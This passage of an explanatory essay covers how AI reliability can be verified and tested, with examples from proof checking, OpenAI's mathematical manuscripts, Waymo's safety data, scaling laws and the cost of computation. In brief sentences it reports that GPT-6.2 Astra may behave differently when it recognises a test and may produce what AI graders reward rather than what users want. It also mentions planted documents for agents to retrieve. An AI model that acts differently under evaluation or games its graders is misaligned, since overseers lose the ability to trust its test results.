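In the formula, the quality of the checker is decisive, and developers can improve it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined many imperfect AI checkers and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. When the combined checkers were used to choose among its answers, Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary open model, became about as accurate as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

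Combined checkers are still vulnerable to common-cause failure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An airline that uses one language model to approve another's refunds may therefore be least protected against requests that mislead both.

### Proof and the wrong specification

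In mathematics, a checker can be nearly perfect. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof. In the formula above, f is practically zero, so even a model that is usually wrong can produce trustworthy proofs if it makes enough attempts.

A programmer can also prove that a program satisfies its specification (a formal description of what it should do) on every possible input. If the specification is right, such a proof establishes zero error in this sense, which no amount of voting or testing can do.

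Suppose the airline's policy grants a refund to anyone who cancels at least 24 hours before departure. A programmer writes the specification using the scheduled departure time and proves that the refund program always follows it. A flight is then delayed by six hours, and a customer cancels 20 hours before the scheduled time, which is 26 hours before the plane will leave. If the airline meant the actual departure, the program wrongly refuses the refund in every such case. The proof also assumes that the times in the booking system are correct. A clause about "exceptional hardship" may have no formal version that the airline would accept.

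Mathematicians also write wrong specifications. Google DeepMind maintains *Formal Conjectures*, a public library of unsolved problems stated in Lean, and its Reservoir page invites contributors to report and fix statements that do not match the original problem. Lean would accept a valid proof of such a statement, even though the proof would be for a different problem.

### The mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI

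A large release of AI mathematics in October 2026 shows why it matters whether proofs have been checked. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October, all from an internal model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them.

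Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For the others, readers have only the written argument. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one of them. The mistake broke that manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two had taken from it. This was a common-cause failure, since a single mistake undermined all three manuscripts. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims, and that the mathematician Alex Townsend of Cornell University expects people to find more errors.

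Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the first ones in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an error rate of 0.4%, but that figure includes only fatal errors that someone had already found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. If wrong signs and similar slips have survived, they are probably in those proofs.

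A Lean version also has limits, as OpenAI's best-known result shows. In September, OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that, in Lemma 8.6, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The Lean code therefore cannot guarantee that the written proof is correct.

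The theorem is probably true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, after checking that the code states the original problem correctly. They still have to check the written argument by hand if they want to learn from it or reuse Lemma 8.6.

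Better tools could make that comparison easier. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker whose reports help a reader match the lemmas and definitions in a formal proof with those in a detailed written one. The paper presents these reports as evidence for a person to weigh, because two proofs can have matching lemmas and definitions without making the same argument.

Mathematicians also want to know whether a result is new, which Lean cannot check. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. The solutions came with Lean versions (Willison, 2026). Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

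## How much testing it takes to show that a system is reliable

An airline has to judge its refund agent mainly by testing it, because nobody can write a Lean proof that the agent will decide every claim correctly. Even if the agent is reliable, a test may be too short to show it. An agent that fails once in 1,000 requests would get all 100 requests in a test right about nine times out of ten, so a perfect score on that test is weak evidence that an agent never fails.

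### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting n requests in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. This gives the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of 3/n or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all n trials. It does not mean that the tested agent has a 95% chance of being good enough. That chance also depends on what the airline knew about the agent beforehand.

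An airline that can tolerate 100 wrong refund decisions in a million would need 30,000 test requests without a mistake to show that its system is reliable enough. For rebooking, where it can tolerate only 10 errors in a million, it would need 300,000. Its staff would also have to work out the right decision for every test request.

An agent has a good chance of passing only if it fails much less often than the airline allows. One that fails at half the allowed rate would get through the 30,000 requests without a failure only 22% of the time, and one that fails at a tenth of the allowed rate would do so 74% of the time. The airline can accept a few failures if it runs a longer test and fixes the length in advance.

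| Failures in the test | Requests needed to show a failure rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

### Failure rates too low to test

By the same rule, confirming the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to fly that many hours.

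Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

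Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation standard after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would affect about one input in 100 trillion, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

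The other shortcut is to run several versions of a program and use the majority output. Engineers could measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time, but they could use those rates alone to calculate the chance that two versions fail together only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

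Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if every failure rate seems equally plausible before testing, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving another year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

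Engineers still use statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for the most critical software, but another part warns that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The refund agent is easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for that first failure falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The airline could replay millions of old refund requests on many computers at once, and its main difficulty would be checking the answers.

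### How far driverless cars have come

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

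Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has almost driven the shorter distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the reductions in crashes that Waymo published. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming that the human rate is exact.

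| Outcome of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Waymo did not need billions of miles to show them, because injuries are much more common than deaths and the reductions are large.

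Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion, and Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. At the national human rate used by Kalra and Paddock, about three people would have died over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their standard. With one fatal crash, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to meet it. The national rate also includes freeways, which the existing comparison leaves out, so it may not be the right benchmark.

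Results for a single city can be misleading. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none. The 100% reduction in Los Angeles is much stronger evidence because human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the distance Waymo drove there.

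### Independent checks and criticism

Peer-reviewed journals have published earlier versions of Waymo's comparison, including one that covered 56.7 million miles. The latest figures use the same methods, but Waymo produced them itself. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study submitted to a journal, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024.

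It was hard to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers because driverless car companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), those included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

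With that many crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance alone. That range does not account for mistakes in the researchers' judgements, which they acknowledge are subjective. But Waymo's true rate would match human drivers' only if the researchers had missed more than two-thirds of the relevant crashes.

The reduction also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a 76% reduction in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

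Critics also object to the human benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that comparing Waymo's new cars with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But emergency braking mostly prevents rear-end crashes, and Waymo's injury crashes fell less in that category (48%) than at intersections (96%). Waymo also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

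Some of Waymo's cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the difference, because crashes that set off airbags fell by just as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes combined safety figures because they can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A low injury rate does not rule out these problems, since a car that blocks an ambulance may never appear in the crash data.

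There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes with injuries, including serious ones, than average human drivers on city streets in these areas. The evidence does not settle how the two compare on deaths, on freeways or in snow, or how Waymo's cars compare with sober and attentive drivers. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough.

### What an update does to the evidence

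The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system, so Pan and colleagues treat any update to an AI system, including one it makes itself, as a repair that needs fresh testing. Suppose the refund agent handles a million requests in a year without a mistake. If the agent never changed, the airline could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below three in a million. But if a supplier replaced the model every month, each version would have handled only about 83,000 requests, and the airline could be 95% confident only that the latest version's failure rate was below 36 in a million.

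The airline could combine the results if it knew that updates never made the agent worse. It doesn't know this, and newer models can be worse in some ways. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less reliable at staying within its limits.

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware. The company announced on 6 October 2026 that a new version of the Ojai vehicle would start carrying passengers within weeks (Waymo, 2026), so the data to June do not include those rides. Waymo says it judges new versions by a separate process that includes simulation and a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

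A large fleet can quickly gather evidence again for common outcomes. Waymo drove about 50.7 million miles between its March and June reports and, judging by its figures, had no additional serious-injury crashes. By the rule of three, that quarter alone would be enough to show a serious-injury crash rate at least 70% below the human one. At that pace, the fleet would need about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's standard requires for deaths. If Waymo updates its cars more often than that, it can never show by driving alone that a single version meets the standard.

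### Shifting inputs and wrong answer keys

A test covers rare kinds of input much less thoroughly than common ones. Suppose the agent gets 30,000 requests right during a normal period, when 1% of requests concern storms. The airline can be confident that the overall failure rate is below 0.01%. But only 300 of those requests were about storms, so the agent could still fail on up to 1% of storm requests. In a week when storms account for 60% of requests, the airline could be confident only that the overall failure rate is below 0.6%, which is 60 times as high.

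The test's answer key can also be wrong, as it was for many of the original airline tasks in τ-bench. If it is wrong for 30 of 30,000 requests, a perfect agent appears to fail 30 times. The airline could not show a failure rate below 0.01% until someone had examined those cases. The airline can at least investigate apparent failures, because it has a list of them.

Wrong decisions that the test accepts are worse because nothing draws attention to them. If checkers notice only a share c of the agent's mistakes, a test with no recorded failures puts the failure rate below

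3/(c × n)

instead of 3/n. Checkers who catch half of the mistakes therefore need twice as many test requests. If the checker is another language model that misreads the airline's policy in the same way as the agent, c is zero for those mistakes, and no number of tests would reveal them.

Test results can also be misleading if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra may sometimes do. More tests of the same kind would not fix this, because they would measure only how the agent behaves in tests.

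### Whether other evidence can replace testing

Engineers don't have to rely on testing alone. They can also use what they know about how a system works, prove some things about it, and introduce it gradually.

Knowing how a system works can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to show that it is reliable. Suppose engineers know that a payment program fails once in a million times if it has the right component and once in 1,000 times if it has the wrong one. At first, they consider the two equally likely. After 10,000 tests without a failure, they can be more than 99.99% sure that the rate is one in a million. The rule of three alone would only put the rate below three in 10,000.

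This works because the engineers know that no failure rates in between are possible. If there had been a 10% chance that the rate was one in 20,000, the same tests would have left that chance at about 12%. Nobody understands the mechanism in language models well enough to rule out such rates. An engineer who claims extreme reliability after a short test is therefore relying mostly on the assumption that they are impossible.

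Simulation is another way to use knowledge of how a system works. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software driving. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to measure them directly, but it depends on how realistic the simulations are and covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

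Formal proof can rule out some failures completely, but only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need such proofs and that the proofs are practical only for suitable designs. The software around a language model can be designed this way, even though the model itself is not. The airline could have ordinary code block every payment above $500 that lacks a supervisor's approval, and prove that this code is correct. It would then know, without testing the model, that the agent cannot make such a payment alone, but it would still need to test the model on smaller refunds.

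Introducing a system gradually lets a company gather evidence while limiting the damage from failures. By the rule of three, after n decisions without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the next n will bring no more than three failures on average. It could start with a few hundred refunds and double the number at each stage, accepting a risk of about three mistakes each time. Waymo expanded much faster. Teoh and colleagues report that its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

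Waiting for better evidence can also do harm. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for accepting less certainty when the existing alternative is also dangerous. It is weaker for automating refund decisions, because experienced staff can keep making them in the meantime.

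Gradual introduction works well for refunds because the airline can survive three mistakes and correct them. It works badly when a single failure is intolerable, so companies have the least room to learn from failures in the uses that need the lowest failure rates. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash each helped end the driverless programmes of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian thrown into its path.

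### Whether unproven reliability is a gap

A system's reliability gap is the difference between its actual failure rate and the rate its use can tolerate. A system that fails less often than its use can tolerate therefore has no gap, even if nobody can prove it. Improving a system can close a reliability gap, but it does not always provide the evidence needed to show that the gap is closed.

Some uses require evidence that a system is reliable. If a regulator allows an AI system to control aircraft only after the manufacturer has shown a failure rate below one per billion hours, a system that is reliable enough can't be used until the manufacturer has shown that it is. Such a system has no reliability gap, but the manufacturer still hasn't met the requirement for evidence, and passengers don't benefit from the system's reliability.

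No finite test can show that a system never fails. But on a fixed mix of inputs, about 3/ε trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below any chosen ε. If a system's failure rate kept falling toward zero, tests could confirm each lower level in turn, so the limits of testing don't show that any reliability gap is permanent. They do make high reliability hard to confirm, because halving the failure rate to be shown doubles the trials needed, while updates and new uses keep reducing the number of past trials that still count.

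## How data and compute decide where failures remain

When testing exposes a reliability gap, developers usually try to close it with more training data, a larger model or more computation for each answer. Increasing one of these helps only until a shortage of another becomes the main cause of failure.

### What scaling laws measure

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size and amount of training data. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "all" comes next, the loss is 0.82. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

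Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 models:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants. E, about 1.69, is the irreducible term, which would remain even if N and D were unlimited, and the rest of the loss is reducible.

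To halve a term with exponent a, developers must multiply its input by 2^(1/a). For the data term, an exponent of 0.28 means 12 times as much text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same results in *Chinchilla Scaling* and estimated that exponent at 0.37, which means 6.5 times as much. The difference grows with each halving, so cutting the data term to an eighth would take about 1,700 times as much text with the lower exponent and 280 times with the higher one.

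The formula also implies that a larger model can still be limited by too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By their fit, an infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have about two-thirds of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and only more data could lower it further. By the later fit, it would have about half.

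Failures in use can shift in the same way. Suppose 500 of the refund agent's 1,000 wrong decisions a year come from missing facts, 300 from poor judgement and 200 from too little reasoning time. If better lookups prevent 450 of the errors caused by missing facts, 550 wrong decisions remain, and poor judgement causes about 55% of them instead of 30%. The agent's judgement is no worse, but it is now the main cause of failure because missing facts cause only 50 errors.

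### Why the irreducible term is not a floor on wrong answers

E measures how unpredictable text is even to an ideal model, which is different from a minimum error rate. Suppose half of the airline's approval letters begin "We are pleased" and the other half "We are happy". No model can predict the third word better than chance, so its average loss on that word is at least ln 2, or 0.69, even though either letter would be correct. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens at each step, and most such choices are harmless.

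A model can also be close to the minimum loss and still make serious mistakes. Suppose one token in 10,000 decides whether a customer gets a refund, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 when it should be almost certain. This adds only 0.00007 to the average loss, but an agent that sampled that token would get half its refund decisions wrong.

Scaling laws are consistent with error falling toward zero, but they suggest that each further halving of the reducible loss requires multiplying an already large amount of data and computing power.

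### Where data run short

Loss varies widely between subjects and languages, which the average doesn't show. Suppose a model trains on ten trillion tokens, and 0.01% of them, or a billion, are in one language. If the lower exponent also held for that language alone, halving its data term would take 12 billion tokens, which could be more than its speakers have ever put online.

Models can apply some of what they learn in one language to another, so the gap between languages with a lot of training text and those with little is smaller than the difference in data alone would suggest. But it was still large in 2025, when *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan et al.) tested 36 models on the same questions in 29 languages. Scores were up to 24 points lower in languages with little training text. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

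Earlier work found the same pattern for rare subjects. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The open model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) reported a similar relationship for image models, whose accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training examples of it grew tenfold.

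Professional work can be difficult for models too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that models scored 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. The top 15 models were sometimes only three percentage points apart, so switching suppliers would not have helped much.

Some of what professionals know is not written down. An experienced refund supervisor at an airline may know which hospital letters to check more closely, but the airline's records show only whether she approved each claim. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where much depends on context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A November follow-up that included their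 successors, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These results do not isolate missing data as the cause, because the tasks are also long and require tools. The AA-Briefcase test shows more directly how the cause of failure changes as models improve. It gives models projects that would take weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable results. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that they can find only by combining several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks.

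### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers can also get training data from a model's own answers through reinforcement learning. This is cheapest when a program can grade the answers, either by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running unit tests on code. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent and an expert's review costs $50, a million dollars would pay for a billion checks or 20,000 reviews.

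As a result, progress would naturally concentrate in mathematics and code, while work without a clear check lagged behind. Models have improved a lot on questions that are easy to mark. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Greg Burnham argues that designers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who outperform AI.

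Progress on tasks that a program can mark is hard to compare with progress on other tasks, because researchers prefer benchmarks of the first kind and have far less data on the rest. Progress can also differ between tasks that both have a clear check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

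Whether skill transfers from checkable work to other work seems to depend on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved its performance in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often reduced it.

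AI has also improved rapidly at work that only people can judge. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at the index's launch and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Better software around the models accounts for an unknown part of the increase. This is good evidence against the claim that progress stops where work can't be checked automatically, although the agent still failed on about five in six projects.

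Developers can also make more work checkable by dividing it into specific requirements. For example, one legal benchmark provides a detailed brief for each assignment and gives a score of zero for a serious factual error. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed this test more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

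A model trained this way may learn to satisfy the list of requirements instead of the client. The commentator thezvi thinks, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, but struggles to work out what users want. If he is right, the remaining failures are in the parts of a task that the listed requirements don't cover.

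### What extra computation buys

After training, developers can still reduce failures by letting a model reason for longer or by comparing several of its answers. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a model given only the original report of a bug fixed it an estimated 47% of the time at a low reasoning setting and 99% at a high one. When given more structured instructions instead of the report, it succeeded 99.6% of the time on average. Clear instructions can therefore substitute for some extra computation.

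Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose longer reasoning adds 50 cents to each refund or rebooking decision and cuts the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. The airline would spend $0.50/0.0009, or about $556, to prevent each mistake. That would save money if a wrong rebooking cost $2,000, but not if a wrong refund cost $50. Expensive reasoning is therefore hardest to justify for large numbers of decisions where each mistake costs little. In SemiAnalysis's *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about whole fields of work, writing that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

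Time can be the tighter limit. In simulations, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra would score 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Few customers would wait even 40 minutes for a reply in a chat window.

A higher price does not always bring more reliability. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a test of how well agents follow company policies. Claude Fable 5 came first at $4.24 per task, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at $7.22 and GPT-5.5 at $5.39. DeepSeek V4 achieved much of the leaders' reliability for $0.40. Toloka sells AI data and testing, so it has an interest in the results, but it plausibly attributes the failures to agents misreading the policies, often in the same way. Reasoning longer does little to help an agent that has misread a policy.

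### How quickly the price is falling

If computation gets much cheaper, mistakes that are too expensive to prevent today will become affordable to prevent. In the refund example, a tenfold drop in the price of computation would cut the cost of preventing a mistake from $556 to $56.

Researchers disagree about how fast prices are falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on each benchmark by the lowest price available. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared the posted prices of hundreds of models after adjusting for their capability.

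| Study | Period | What it prices | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Reaching a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | Reaching a given benchmark score | 13 times |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token from a model of given capability | About 40%, or 1.7 times |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models. Zhu's figure covers all the models on sale, while the estimates of faster price declines track the cheapest ones. But when Zhu tracked only the lowest price among the more capable models, it fell about 57% a year, or by a factor of 2.3, which is still much slower than those estimates.

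Pricing tokens instead of whole answers doesn't explain the rest. Newer models tend to use more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer should fall more slowly than the price of a token. The periods covered may matter more, because Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Developers may also have tuned cheap models to well-known benchmarks, so that a given score now represents less capability.

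Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task. In the November version of the paper, he withdrew an earlier result because he could not tell from the data whether the price had risen or fallen. The series covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so it does not contradict Roodman's estimate.

How fast costs fall determines how long a gap caused by cost would last. If the reliability an airline needs costs 100 times what it can afford, the airline would wait less than two years at Roodman's rate and about nine years at Zhu's. Both rates are for average capability, though, and the cost of achieving a very low failure rate could fall faster or slower.

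The best results also tend to be expensive when they first appear. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, even as the price of matching older performance fell. They associate about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with higher spending. Spending mattered much less for mathematics and software. This fits an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has grown just as fast when the agents may cost no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost.

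### Whether the remedies will dissolve each shortage

Optimists expect synthetic data, retrieval and cheaper computation to remove these shortages one after another. Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training, works well where a program can check it. The airline could generate a million imaginary claims, use ordinary code to decide those that follow exact rules, and train its agent on the results, but it would still need people to judge claims of "exceptional hardship".

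Miao and Kearns found that models learned faster when fewer of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Rewriting a rare fact in several ways might therefore help a model remember it, but rewriting can't supply a fact that nobody recorded.

Synthetic data can make rare things rarer. If a model produces a phrase once in 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences will omit it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on a sample that omits it may never learn it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such losses build up over successive models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it.

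Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieving documents made a model's accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in its training data, but somebody has to keep those documents correct. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. They also cite work showing that attackers can plant documents for an agent to retrieve.

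The optimists have a good case that AI can become reliable enough for a single use. The airline can keep its policy documents up to date, pay for longer reasoning on expensive decisions and ask supervisors to record their reasons. None of these steps requires a scientific breakthrough, though each takes effort.

Adequate reliability everywhere would require people to relieve the shortages in every field, including those where information is slow to produce. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical side of scientific research will advance less than the digital side by 2030, and that this lag will attract more money and effort. More money can pay for more laboratories and larger trials, but researchers still have to wait five years to learn how a drug affects patients after five years.

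## How institutional budgets decide where failures remain

An airline may sensibly decide not to pay for a more reliable refund agent, even if it can afford one, because eventually the next improvement costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. The airline reaches that point sooner when improvements cost more or when it bears less of the loss from each mistake.

### The cheapest failure rate

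In a simple model with invented numbers, the agent decides a million requests a year, and each mistake costs the airline $50. If the agent decided every request wrongly, the airline's yearly loss, L, would be $50 million. At a failure rate of e, mistakes cost the airline L × e a year, in addition to what it spends on prevention.

Suppose the airline prevents mistakes by testing. The number of test requests needed, and so the cost, rises roughly in proportion to 1/e. The airline's total cost is then

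L × e + c/e

where c sets the price of testing. The total is lowest at e = √(c/L). If c is $50, that is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The airline spends $50,000 on testing and loses another $50,000 to mistakes. Halving the failure rate again would save $25,000 in mistakes but add $50,000 in testing.

Independent votes are cheaper, because each extra vote divides the number of errors by a constant factor. The total cost becomes

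L × e + c × ln(1/e)

which is lowest at e = c/L. If c is $5,000, the best failure rate is 1 in 10,000. At that price, each additional nine of reliability costs about one cent per request.

The table adds a case in which each mistake costs a hundred times as much.

| Method | Loss per mistake | Best failure rate | Yearly loss from mistakes | Yearly cost of prevention |
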